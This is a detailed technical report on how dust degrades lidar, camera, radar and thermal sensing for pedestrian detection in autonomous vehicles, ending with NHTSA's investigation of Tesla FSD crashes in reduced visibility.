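In *Dust Filtering in LIDAR Point Clouds Using Deep Learning for Mining Applications*, Cavieres, Cruz and Ruiz-del-Solar (2025) trained a network on each point's position, intensity and displacement from the nearest point in the previous scan. They collected about 14,000 scans with an Ouster OS0 lidar, half of them from a moving robot in a dry, windy field. They used the robot's measured motion to line up its successive scans. The last column of the table is an estimate from their averaged accuracy scores.

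| Filter, on the moving robot | Dust points found | Share of deleted points that were dust | Real points deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIDROR | 98% | 18% | about 20% |
| Earlier neural network | 94% | 46% | about 6% |
| New neural network | 97% | 70% | about 1 to 2% |

LIDROR did far worse here than in its developers' own test, but the comparison may be unfair. Cavieres and colleagues tried minimum search radii of only 0.001 and 0.01. If these are in metres, real points would rarely have enough neighbours within the radius, so LIDROR would delete almost everything below its intensity threshold.

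The new network took about 0.07 seconds per run on an older graphics card, fast enough for a lidar that scans ten times a second. It also worked fairly well in unfamiliar surroundings. When the team trained it only on recordings from a stationary lidar, the most precise version found 94% of the dust in the moving robot's recordings, and 64% of the points it deleted were dust.

A car moves much faster than the robot, so its successive scans are harder to line up. An error of 1 degree in the car's estimated rotation shifts a point 40 m away by 70 cm, enough to make a stationary person seem to move between scans, as dust does.

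### The construction truck

Otsuki and colleagues built a simpler filter into the Autoware software of a large dump truck with Hesai AT128 lidars. It works in five steps:

1. Each lidar reports its last returns.
2. The software flags every point below an intensity threshold set for that lidar.
3. It merges the data from all the lidars and keeps the flagged points.
4. It separates the ground from everything above it.
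5. It deletes the flagged points above the ground and passes the rest to the detector.

The software flags points before merging the lidar data because different lidar models can give the same surface different intensities. It deletes them later because removing low-intensity points too early makes the estimate of the ground unstable. The researchers chose to filter by intensity because comparing every point with its neighbours usually takes too long for real-time driving, but they don't report how long their own filter takes.

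In their scene, the cones and mannequin behind the dust cloud were bright enough to remain after filtering with an intensity threshold of 1. The ground behind the dust was not, because most of its points had the same low intensity values as the dust.

The angle of the beam probably explains much of this difference. The beam from a lidar 2 m above flat ground hits the surface 20 m away at such a shallow angle that the return is only a tenth as strong as it would be head-on, and dust weakens it further. The filter keeps the ground points because the software has already identified them as ground, but it could remove points from a dark coat that returned equally little light.

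The scene is one example, so it doesn't show how often the filter deletes people. Otsuki and colleagues report no miss rates, and they don't say what the mannequin was wearing or how much light the dust blocked.

### A dark coat behind the dust

The danger can be estimated from the intensity scale. Afzalaghaeinaeini and colleagues used a Velodyne VLP-16. According to Autoware's *Point cloud pre-processing design*, this lidar gives ordinary surfaces an intensity equal to their percentage reflectance, from 0 to 100, and gives retroreflectors 101 to 255. The infrared-dark cotton prints reflect 4%, so they should have an intensity of about 4 in clear air, well within the range of dust.

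The scale corrects for distance, but presumably not for light lost in dust. For a person at distance *R*, the recorded intensity would then be roughly

100*ρ* · exp(−2*aR*)

where *ρ* is the reflectance of the clothing and *a* is the extinction coefficient of the dust. The table gives the results for a person 20 m away, the distance within which the car in the braking example can stop from about 30 mph.

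| Clothing | Clear air | 200 m visibility | 100 m visibility | 50 m visibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black cotton T-shirt knit (67%) | 67 | 31 | 14 | 3 |
| Blue camouflage cotton (19%) | 19 | 9 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Black cotton print (4%) | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

LIDROR's threshold of 8 would make points on the black print candidates for deletion even on a clear day, as well as points on the camouflage at 100 m visibility and on the T-shirt at 50 m. LIDROR might still keep these points because they have neighbours, but dust also leaves holes in a person's point cloud, so this protection is less reliable.

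A threshold of 1 is much safer. It would keep the T-shirt in every case and remove the black print only at 100 m visibility or less, where the lidar is close to failing to detect it anyway. But the construction filter has no neighbour check as a backup. It is also unclear how well this estimate applies to the AT128, because Autoware's driver copies intensity values from Hesai lidars without converting them to the Velodyne scale.

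Evidence from other conditions supports the concern. *Robust 3D Object Detection using Probabilistic Point Clouds from Single-Photon LiDARs* (2025) found that deleting weak points removed a lot of noise but also real points, so the detector missed more distant objects. The noise was not dust, and the missed objects included chairs and nightstands. Dark surfaces can also disappear before any filter runs. In a rainy street scene in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), a black car produced almost no lidar points, while the white car beside it looked normal.

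### Ways to protect people from the filter

One option is to delete weak points only near the sensor, where dust echoes are strongest. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) describes drones that do this underground, where their propellers blow dust into the air. On a car, this filter would keep every point from a pedestrian beyond the chosen radius, but it would also keep the dust from a truck 30 m ahead.

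The software can also filter out dust after grouping the points into objects. Autoware's *low_intensity_cluster_filter*, meant for raindrops and splashes, removes objects whose average intensity is below a threshold, set to 1 by default. By default it applies only to objects of unknown class, so it never removes anything the detector has labelled a pedestrian. This protects someone in a dark coat whom the detector recognises, but not someone in an infrared-dark costume whom it has left unclassified. Class-free detection exists partly to detect such people.

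A car should also treat the space behind deleted dust as unknown, not empty. Stanislas and colleagues did this in their obstacle test, so removing a cloud did not mark the path behind it as clear. The planner could then slow the car until the lidar can measure that space again.

### What a proper test would measure

A proper test would use dummies in clothes with known infrared reflectance, including a very dark coat and a high-visibility vest. The dummies would stand or move 10 to 60 m from the lidar, in dust of measured density. Running the same recordings through the detector with and without the filter would show which dummies the filter deleted and which the lidar never detected.

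The researchers should report results per person as well as per point. Useful measures include the share of crossings in which the detector misses the person, the longest gap in detection and the distance at which the tracker first confirms a track. The researchers should also count false obstacles and repeat the analysis at several thresholds, because a filter can always keep more people in the data by removing less dust.

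To show with 95% confidence that a filter loses fewer than 1% of people, such a test would need about 300 independent crossings without a loss. Thousands of scans of one mannequin would not be a substitute, because they all share the same clothes and much the same dust.

### From building sites to streets

Lidar echoes behave in basically the same way on streets as in mines, so using the last return should help a robotaxi see through a thin dust cloud, just as it helps a dump truck. The order of steps in the construction filter also makes sense on any road. Autoware's default road pipeline uses a different noise filter, *ring_outlier_filter*, which targets insects and rain by detecting sudden jumps in distance between successive points. A dense dust cloud with a fairly smooth front could get past it.

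Construction workers usually wear high-visibility clothing with reflective strips that return far more light than dust does, so a filter that never deletes a worker could still delete a pedestrian in a dark coat. Mines also restrict who may enter, while a city street has children, people in costumes and people sitting on the kerb.

Good results for vehicles may not apply to pedestrians either. *Vehicle Autonomy to Ecosystem Intelligence*, a review of research on surface mining, reports nearly 90% accuracy in recognising vehicles with lidar, but says that pedestrians remain hard to detect at long stopping distances because they are small and produce few points.

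A dust filter that also removes people does little harm if the car uses the filtered data only to locate itself. *2Fast-2Lamaa* (2024) reports that removing weak lidar returns greatly improved a vehicle's estimate of its own position on an extremely dusty farm road. That estimate depends on fixed surroundings, so removing people might even improve it. A car could use one filtered point cloud to locate itself and a less heavily filtered one to look for people.

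## What cameras, radar and thermal sensors add in dust

Dust affects radar less than any other sensor on a car, but radar records too little detail to replace cameras or lidar. Ordinary cameras lose contrast in dust. Thermal cameras can still pick out a warm body where ordinary cameras can't, unless the background is about equally warm. No published test seems to compare pedestrian detection by all these sensors in dust of known density, so most of the measurements below come from artificial fog or smoke.

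### Cameras lose contrast

Dust removes some of the light travelling from a person to the camera, and it scatters sunlight or headlight glare into the lens. Both effects shift every colour in the image towards the colour of the dust. At distance *R*, a fraction exp(−*aR*) of the original contrast remains, where *a* is the extinction coefficient. The exponent for lidar has an extra factor of 2 because its light makes a round trip.

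The table gives results for a person 40 m away. The last column assumes a grey coat that, in clear air, differs from the road behind it by 20 of a camera's 256 brightness levels.

| Visibility | Camera contrast remaining | Laser light remaining | Coat's difference from the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 m | 46% | 21% | 9 levels |
| 100 m | 21% | 4% | 4 levels |
| 50 m | 4% | 0.2% | under 1 level |

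Software can stretch the contrast, but this also amplifies the camera's noise. The contrast depends on clothing too. A black coat that differs from pale dust by 150 levels would still differ by about 7 at 50 m visibility, when the grey coat has effectively disappeared.

A lidar sometimes does better than a camera, although by this table it should do worse. A camera adds up all the light that reaches a pixel, including light from the dust. A lidar records when each echo arrives, so it can separate a dust echo at 5 m from a person's echo at 20 m, as long as the person's echo is strong enough to detect.

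Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, showed an example from a dust storm in Phoenix, according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). The camera image showed almost nothing, while the lidar data clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside. Examples with real dust and a real pedestrian are rare in this field. But Waymo chose this one, and without knowing the visibility or the distance to the pedestrian, readers can infer little about how often lidar would succeed.

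### Radar passes through dust

Dust grains are at most about 0.08 mm wide, a fiftieth of the wavelength of a car's radar, and particles that much smaller than a wave scatter very little of it. *Radar-Only Off-Road Local Navigation* (2023) gives this as the reason radar at 77 to 81 GHz can penetrate dust. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a survey, describes the effect of fog and smoke on these radar waves as negligible and finds that lidar is affected most.

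The best pedestrian measurements come from fog. In *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024), Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues placed an adult dummy in a hall at eight distances, from 3 to 44 m, in front of a car with a radar and a lidar. They filled the hall with fog, reducing visibility to 20 m and then to 6 m. The fog affected the lidar far more than the radar. With their published values, the formula they fitted to the lidar measurements gives a maximum range of about 22 m in the thinner fog and 9 m in the denser.

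The comparison favours radar somewhat, because the researchers required ten points on the dummy for a lidar detection but only one for a radar detection. A single radar point shows that something is there but can't identify it as a person. Very heavy artificial rain also affected the radar, which recorded more points than expected at distances up to 15 m.

People also reflect radar weakly. The returned power falls with the fourth power of distance, so if a person reflects a tenth as much as a car, the radar's maximum range for detecting the person is 56% of its range for the car. The shorter range is manageable by itself, but the strong echo from a parked car can hide the weaker one from a person beside it, which is a bigger problem.

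The smallest angle at which radar can separate two objects is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. With a 4 mm wave and a 10 cm antenna, the limit is about 2.3 degrees, or 1.6 m at a distance of 40 m. A person standing 1 m from a parked car at that distance could merge with it in the radar data. The example lidar's points are 7 cm apart at the same distance.

Radar can still separate a person from a parked car if the person is moving towards or away from the sensor, because it measures speed directly. It has more trouble with someone standing still, because their echo shows the same speed as echoes from the road, the kerb and the car. *Ambient awareness for agricultural robotic vehicles* (2021) adds that radar's limited resolution and mirror-like reflections make it hard to extract the features software needs to classify an object.

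One advantage of radar's coarse beams is that they cover small objects that can fall between two narrow lidar beams and produce no lidar return. The radar echo from such objects is weak, however.

### Thermal cameras detect body heat

A thermal camera records heat radiation, usually at wavelengths of 8 to 14 µm. It needs no light source, and the radiation crosses the dust only once.

Rivera Velázquez, Khoudour and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Thermal Imaging Performance under Extreme Foggy Conditions*, tested four thermal cameras in a 30 m fog chamber. A pedestrian and an electric car stood or moved slowly 10 to 25 m away. The object detector YOLOv5s, which was not retrained on thermal images, detected the pedestrian at least 90% of the time with the two cameras that had the narrowest fields of view, 18 and 30 degrees.

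The researchers consider these two cameras usable down to a visibility of 13 m. That is about 17 m on the scale used for dust above, which defines visibility by a 2% threshold instead of their 5%. Three of the researchers worked for ADASKY, which made the cameras. The distances were also short, since a car can stop within 25 m only if it is travelling at about 35 mph or less.

A thermal camera with a narrow field of view puts more pixels on a person. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a recent automotive thermal camera with images 640 pixels wide. With an 18-degree field of view, a person 40 m away would be about 25 pixels wide in those images, compared with 5 pixels with a 90-degree view. But an 18-degree camera covers a strip only 3 m wide 10 m away, so it would miss someone about to step off a nearby kerb. The review also lists high prices and images that lack surface texture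 as drawbacks of thermal cameras.

How far the fog results apply to dust depends on grain size. *A High-Performance Thermal Infrared Object Detection Framework with Centralized Regulation* (2025) lists the ability to penetrate dust as an advantage of thermal imaging. This should hold for the fine haze that lingers after a storm, because its grains are much smaller than the wavelength of the infrared light. But grains tens of micrometres wide, such as those a truck throws up, should block heat radiation about as well as they block visible light.

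Hot ground also limits thermal cameras. Skin is usually at about 33 °C, and a road surface passes through that temperature as it warms in the morning and cools in the evening. Around those times, a person has little thermal contrast with the road, an effect called thermal crossover. On a desert afternoon the asphalt may be at 60 °C, so a person looks cooler than the background, and a detector trained mostly on warm figures at night may not recognise them. The fog chamber was a fairly hard test because its two sections averaged 30 and 37 °C, close to skin temperature.

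Insulating clothing also hides heat. The outside of a thick winter coat is close to air temperature, so a thermal camera detects mainly the face and hands. An inflatable costume could be worse, because its fan keeps blowing outside air between the wearer and the fabric. The camera might record a large, cool shape with little sign of a person inside, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Shifting trust when a sensor degrades

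When dust makes a camera miss more people, its failure to detect anyone becomes weaker evidence that the road is clear. Fusion software can account for this with Bayes' rule. If a sensor reports nothing, then

odds of a person afterwards = odds before × *m*/(1 − *f*)

- *m* is the probability that the sensor misses a person who is there, in the current conditions.
- *f* is the probability that it reports a person when nobody is there.

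Suppose radar alone gives a 70% probability that a person is ahead, while the camera and lidar detect nothing. Assume for simplicity that *f* is close to zero and that camera and lidar misses are independent in the current conditions. If the software uses a clear-weather miss rate of 5% for both, the probability drops to 0.6%. That is below even the 1% cut-off for a system that treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false detection, so the car drives on. But if dust has raised both miss rates to 80%, the correct probability is 60%, and the car should brake.

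*TriNetra* (2026) measured how much such adjustments help in a surveillance system with an ordinary camera and a thermal camera. The system's software rates the thermal image from 0 to 1 according to its contrast, sharpness, saturation and agreement with the ordinary image. This rating controls how much the thermal data influence detection. The researchers corrupted the thermal images and compared four settings.

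| Use of the corrupted thermal data | Average precision |
| --- | --- |
| Adjusted to the measured quality | 43.6% |
| Fixed share | 38.4% |
| Always used in full | 29.2% |
| Never used | 25.0% |

Ignoring a bad sensor hurt detection even more than relying on it completely. A detector designed for an ordinary camera alone might have done better than the result in the last row, because the detector tested was trained to use both sensors.

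A system can also switch from one sensor to another. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, October 2026) describes a ground robot that does this to work out its position in a tunnel without satellite navigation. The robot normally combines lidar with motion sensors. A neural network trained only on data from clear air checks the lidar data for unusual changes, such as fewer points or a different spread of intensities. If these changes persist, or if no new lidar scan arrives for 1.5 seconds, the robot uses radar in place of lidar.

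The team tested only dense artificial smoke, although the study's title mentions airborne obscurants in general. In one tunnel run, the robot switched to radar after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the lidar data stopped arriving. The lidar-based position eventually became so inaccurate that its root-mean-square difference from the robot's chosen position was 18 km. By the same measure, the chosen position differed from the radar estimate by about 1.1 m. This close match was partly inevitable because the robot used the radar estimate for most of the run. The team also had no independent record of the true path.

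None of this involved detecting pedestrians. Radar can help estimate position in a tunnel even when it lacks the detail to identify a person, because the walls are large and fixed. The timing would also need to change for a car, because the software averages its warning signal over 50 lidar scans. That takes 10 seconds at five scans a second, and a car at 40 mph travels about 180 m in that time.

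### Why two sensors can fail together

Dust degrades cameras and lidar at the same time, so their errors are not independent. If they were independent and each sensor missed 5% of pedestrians, both would miss the same person only 0.25% of the time.

Suppose each of two sensors misses 1% of people in clear air and 81% in dense dust, and 5% of encounters happen in dense dust. Each sensor then misses 5% of people overall. Both miss the same person in 3.3% of encounters, nearly all of them in dense dust. That is 13 times the 0.25% you get by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

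The table shows what a third sensor would add if a second camera had the same miss rates as the first and radar missed 5% of people in any weather. These numbers are invented, and a real radar may well miss more pedestrians.

| Sensors | People missed by all of them |
| --- | --- |
| Camera and lidar, if errors were independent | 0.25% |
| Camera and lidar, with shared dust | 3.3% |
| The same, plus a second camera | 2.7% |
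| The same, plus radar | 0.16% |

A sensor with different weaknesses therefore helps much more than another copy of one the car already has. In a talk quoted in the forum post *Waymo’s co-ceo presents on AI driving*, Dolgov similarly said that redundancy does not require different kinds of sensor, but that a company that needs spare sensors anyway might as well choose ones that work on different physical principles.

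Clothing can also cause cameras and lidar to miss the same person, as the dark objects in the Audi recordings suggest. At night, someone wearing black cotton that reflects little near-infrared light is hard for both sensors to detect, and dust would make detection harder still. Radar and thermal cameras should help most in this case because they do not depend on how well cloth reflects visible or near-infrared light.

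### The camera-only dispute

Tesla objects to extra sensors because they can contradict the cameras. In August 2025, Elon Musk wrote that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention" and asked which sensor should take priority when their readings conflict, Electrek (2025) reported. Tesla's engineers had reportedly tried to persuade him to keep radar. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, argued in January 2026 that self-driving is an AI problem, not a sensor problem, since people drive with their eyes, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Waymo rejects Tesla's cameras only approach*.

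The concern about contention between sensors is partly justified. Autoware's optional lidar filter can delete correct detections, and *TriNetra* performed much worse when it gave corrupted data full weight. Radar can also cause false alarms at bridges and metal plates. Each extra sensor adds cost, calibration work and another part that can break.

The answer to Musk's question is that the software should give more weight to whichever sensor is more reliable in the current conditions. Disagreement is also useful because it shows that at least one sensor is wrong and gives the car a reason to slow down. Several cameras may not provide that warning if the same dust makes the road look empty in all their images. Leaving out lidar and radar does not entirely remove disagreement, since a Tesla Cybercab has eight cameras, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, and its software still has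 to reconcile their images.

Dolgov accepts part of Tesla's argument, saying that cameras alone are a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human drivers. But he thinks that if a company wants to do much better than people, weak sensing will make safety level off too early. Human eyes are also a poor standard for dust, since Arizona tells drivers to pull off the road in a dust storm.

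In October 2026, Tesla extended its robotaxi hours in Austin from 10 pm to 11 pm, and Musk said the main remaining task was to avoid pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, presents this low-contrast problem as the kind that lidar and radar solve. Lidar would remove the dependence on light, but it would not make the task easy, because at 40 m the example lidar would get only about five points from a kitten 30 cm long and 15 cm tall.

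Crash records cannot settle the dispute. Electrek contrasts Waymo, which has 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, with Tesla's robotaxis, which crash at about three times the human rate. These figures count different kinds of crash, and the companies also differ in their maps, software, routes and experience.

A better test would run the same car's software with and without each sensor, after retraining it for each combination. Waymo told Axios that it had compared combinations while training its models and found visibility far better with all three sensor types, but it has not published the figures. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) says the company's cars successfully drive through sandstorms, but does not say how dense the dust was. The physics and the limited evidence favour using several sensor types on driverless cars in dust, but they do not show how large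 the benefit is.

### Mark Rober's comparison

The best-known public comparison is a March 2025 video by Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer. He tested a Tesla with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, against a Lexus prototype carrying a Luminar lidar. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Alleged Self-Driving Tech Defeated By YouTuber With Cartoon-Style Foam Wall* and Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall* describe the tests.

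| Test | Tesla | Lexus with lidar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child-sized dummy standing in the road | Stopped | Stopped |
| Dummy emerging from behind a car | Stopped | Stopped |
| Dummy in artificial fog | Hit it | Stopped |
| Dummy behind heavy artificial rain | Had trouble detecting it | Stopped, after the water briefly hid the dummy |
| Wall painted to look like the road ahead | Hit it | Stopped |

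The fog test is more relevant to dust than the painted wall test, which got most of the attention. The fog test fits the argument that lidar can separate a person's echo from the echoes of particles in front of them, although fog is only a substitute for dust.

The comparison had serious flaws. An update to *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall* (George, 2025) lists three that The Verge had pointed out: Autopilot was apparently off in parts of the test, Rober used several takes, and Luminar promoted the video. Critics quoted by Futurism alleged that Luminar had paid Rober, and they said he should have used Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system. The two cars also had different software and brakes, so the results cannot show how much of the difference came from lidar.

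Rober replied by publishing raw footage of the wall test. According to The Express Tribune, he said the system had disengaged 17 frames before the impact and that his feet were not on the pedals. If the camera recorded 30 frames a second and the car was travelling at about 40 mph, the car was about 10 m from the wall when the system disengaged. It would have needed about 23 m to stop, so the system had already failed to react in time. The footage does not resolve the objection about Full Self-Driving.

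Tesla North's *Busted* (2025), a strongly pro-Tesla article, quotes a critic who called the fog and rain tests irrelevant because nobody would drive without being able to see. That is a fair objection to using the fog test to predict ordinary crashes. But drivers do run into sudden dust and fog, and a car that cannot detect what is ahead should slow down. This is also an issue in a federal investigation of Tesla.

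## How a car recognises that it cannot see, and what happened on the road

A pedestrian detector finds no people whether the road is empty or a dust cloud hides everything on it. Degradation detection is software that checks whether the sensors still work well enough for that result to be reliable. If it works, the car can slow down or warn the driver before reaching whatever is in the dust.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether this software fails in Teslas. It has linked nine crashes, one of them fatal, to poor visibility. All nine involved Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, so the investigation does not measure how well lidar or driverless cars cope with dust.

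### Signs of a degraded sensor

For a camera, the most direct sign is lost contrast. Since contrast falls exponentially with distance in dust, software can estimate the extinction coefficient *a* by comparing two similar lane markings. If a marking at distance *R*₁ differs in brightness from the road by *D*₁, and one further away at *R*₂ differs by *D*₂, then

*a* = ln(*D*₁/*D*₂) / (*R*₂ − *R*₁)

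If a marking 40 m away has half the contrast of one 20 m away, *a* is about 0.035 per metre and visibility is about 113 m. Worn paint or a shadow would distort this estimate, so the software would need to average many pairs of markings.

Glare pushes part of the image to maximum brightness. Dirt on the lens blurs the same part of every image. Condensation can be harder to notice. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, it can form between a Tesla camera's lens and outer cover, and the software sometimes fails to detect it.

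A degraded lidar loses range. If it normally receives returns from the road surface up to 60 m away and these suddenly stop at 25 m, dust is one likely reason. Wet asphalt is another, since it reflects much of the light away from the sensor. A map can help distinguish between the two. If it shows a signpost 50 m ahead but the lidar receives no return from it, there is probably a problem with the air or the sensor.

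Disagreement between sensors is a third sign, for instance when radar tracks a vehicle 60 m ahead and the camera detector finds nothing there.

Developers can combine such signs with fixed rules or train a classifier on labelled examples. Tesla seems to use a classifier, because NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks the company for the training data, thresholds and error counts of two versions of its software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker".

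A classifier like this faces the same trade-off as a pedestrian detector. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the software recognises 95% of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in 1% of normal ones. It would then raise about ten false alarms for every correct one, and drivers would soon learn to ignore its alarms.

That may be why developers soften their alerts. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver who is looking at the road could easily miss a silent yellow message. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of how the change affected drivers. It also asked whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking made the software miss real degradation more often.

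### Why a late warning is useless at speed

A car that detects degradation can slow down, alert its driver, or pull over and stop. Its operator can also keep it off the road in the first place. Slowing down is the most basic response. To stop in time for anything it detects, a car must satisfy

*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *D*

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay before braking, *b* is its deceleration and *D* is the distance at which it can detect an obstacle. If *D* is 50 m and the car brakes by itself after 0.5 seconds, as in the 40 mph example, the highest safe speed is about 52 mph. If it has to rely on a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, the limit is about 40 mph.

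A warning has to leave time for both the reaction and the braking. In the table, a car travels at 65 mph towards a stopped vehicle, with the same 1.5-second reaction time and a deceleration of 7 m/s². The first column gives the time the car would take to reach the vehicle without slowing down.

| Time left when the warning sounds | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 4 s | Car stops about 12 m short |
| 3 s | Impact at about 34 mph |
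| 2 s | Impact at about 57 mph |
| 1 s | Impact at 65 mph |

A warning one second before a collision has no effect, because the car crashes before the driver touches the brake. Even a 1.5-second reaction time is optimistic for someone who has supervised a car for an hour without having to do anything.

Part of the available time has already passed when the warning sounds. NHTSA asked Tesla to list separately how long its software takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, to determine whether FSD should stay on, and to alert the driver. At 65 mph, a car travels 29 m during each second of delay.

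The car can gain time by slowing down while the software is still uncertain. Braking at 2 m/s² for five seconds would reduce its speed from 65 to about 43 mph over 120 m. Gentle braking also gives the traffic behind more time to react, which matters because those drivers may be in the same dust. That also makes stopping in the lane much more dangerous, but the car can pull over only if it can find the edge of the road.

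### The federal investigation of Tesla

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in which a car with FSD on had entered an area of poor visibility. A Tesla killed a pedestrian in one of these crashes, and another crash reportedly injured someone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) covers about 2.4 million vehicles.

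NHTSA at first suspected a broad defect, which its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) describes as a failure of FSD to fully detect reduced visibility or respond appropriately to it. The agency also thought drivers might not realise that they had to decide whether conditions were suitable for FSD.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed second stage of an investigation. By then it had counted nine crashes, still with one death and one injury, and planned to examine six more incidents. The number of vehicles had risen to 3,203,754 because NHTSA had added newer model years, so the increase does not mean that the fault had spread.

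The suspected defect had also narrowed to a failure of Tesla's degradation detection to recognise when the cameras' view is degraded and warn the driver appropriately. This is a more reasonable standard for a camera-only system, since no ordinary camera can see through dense dust, but software can be expected to detect when the image has lost detail. Tesla might therefore be able to satisfy the regulator with better warnings, without adding a sensor.

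NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the first stage, reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. By the calculation above, an alert that late would be useless at motorway speed. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

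Those crashes involved other vehicles, but if FSD misses a car in glare or dust, it would probably also miss a pedestrian at the same distance.

### The fatal crash and the other eight

Sun glare, not dust, appears to have caused the poor visibility in the fatal crash. An Associated Press report republished by KQED gives the police account. Shortly after 5 pm on 27 November 2023 (NHTSA gives the date as the 28th), two cars collided and blocked part of Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona. Johna Story, 71, and another person got out of their Toyota to direct traffic around the wreck. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and killed Story.

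Arizona police said the sun was in the Tesla driver's eyes and that glare had also contributed to the first collision, according to *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona*. They did not charge the driver. Carscoops reports that video from the Tesla shows direct sunlight obscuring the road ahead.

The crash shows a weakness of human supervision, because the same low sun affected both the cameras and the driver's eyes, as dust would. A warning that the cameras could no longer see well might have been most useful when the driver could see little, if it left enough time to slow down.

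The public documents do not give enough detail to classify the other eight crashes in the same way. NHTSA lists glare, fog and airborne dust together as causes without saying which applied to which crash. Its July 2026 letter refers to "known crash scenarios (fog, glare, airborne dust)", which suggests that at least one crash involved dust. If fog also accounts for at least one, the total for dust could be from one to seven.

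Two of the nine crashes are even harder to trace because NHTSA cites information from the manufacturer for them and lists public report numbers only for the other seven.

### Tesla's update and photon counting

Tesla introduced degradation detection in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar. It reported the Arizona crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing a software update the next day. The timing suggests that the report and the update were connected, although NHTSA does not say so.

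Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had already been installed. Even if Tesla is right, this is a weak result, because an earlier alert could affect a crash without preventing it, and the update would apparently have made no difference in the other six. Nobody outside the investigation knows which three crashes Tesla meant, so it is unclear whether they include the fatal one or any that happened in dust.

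NHTSA raises concerns about the software "both as originally deployed and later updated" in the document that opened its engineering analysis, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also presented a different solution, "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw brightness readings instead of a processed image. This could plausibly help with glare, because processing often compresses very bright and very dark areas and discards detail the sensor recorded. But using raw readings cannot recover anything from pixels that the sun has saturated.

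Raw data might also help somewhat in dust. At 50 m visibility, the grey coat in the earlier example differs from the road by less than one of 256 brightness levels. A sensor with 4,096 levels would record a difference of about 14 levels. But light scattered by the dust adds random noise, which could well exceed this difference in a single pixel, so the software would have to combine many pixels to find the person. Tesla's reported claim was about glare, and a similar claim about dust would need separate evidence.

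Such evidence may exist, since Tesla gave NHTSA a presentation on photon counting in July 2025 that included data from low-visibility situations. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), the company asked the agency not to release the material, saying competitors could benefit from it. Such requests are common, but this one leaves outsiders unable to check the claim.

### The "Radar Saves Us" document

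NHTSA sent Tesla a second, much longer list of questions on 2 July 2026. The most discussed question concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had submitted in answer to the first list. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only detection and to changes in Tesla's degradation detection. The agency asked for the emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments behind the document.

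The document may be an admission that the cars were safer with radar, as its title suggests. But it is not public, and we cannot tell from the title alone whether it describes test results, one engineer's argument or something else. Even a clear finding in favour of radar would be weak evidence about lidar, because dust affects lidar far more.

NHTSA's questions about photon counting are more specific. The agency wants to know which cars and software versions have it, how it performed in tests, and whether it would have improved detection in each of the crashes. It also asked whether Tesla changed the thresholds of its degradation detection because of photon counting. This matters because a developer that trusts the new image data might let FSD continue in conditions that previously triggered an alert.

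NHTSA also asked whether 15 public statements about FSD are accurate, including Tesla's claim that it "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these claims has little reason to take over when dust appears. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, had already written to Tesla that promoting FSD to drowsy drivers conflicts with its own instruction to stay attentive.

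Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer. A week before the deadline, it asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the individual crashes. Tesla said that locating and compiling the material would take longer than planned. NHTSA agreed the next day and set a new deadline of 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

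That memo appears to be the latest official document on the case, and Tesla's answers do not seem to be public. Tesla asked for confidentiality when it answered the first list in December 2024, so much of the new material may not be released either. Electrek reports that an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, so a decision would come by about September 2027. NHTSA can then close the case or press for a recall.

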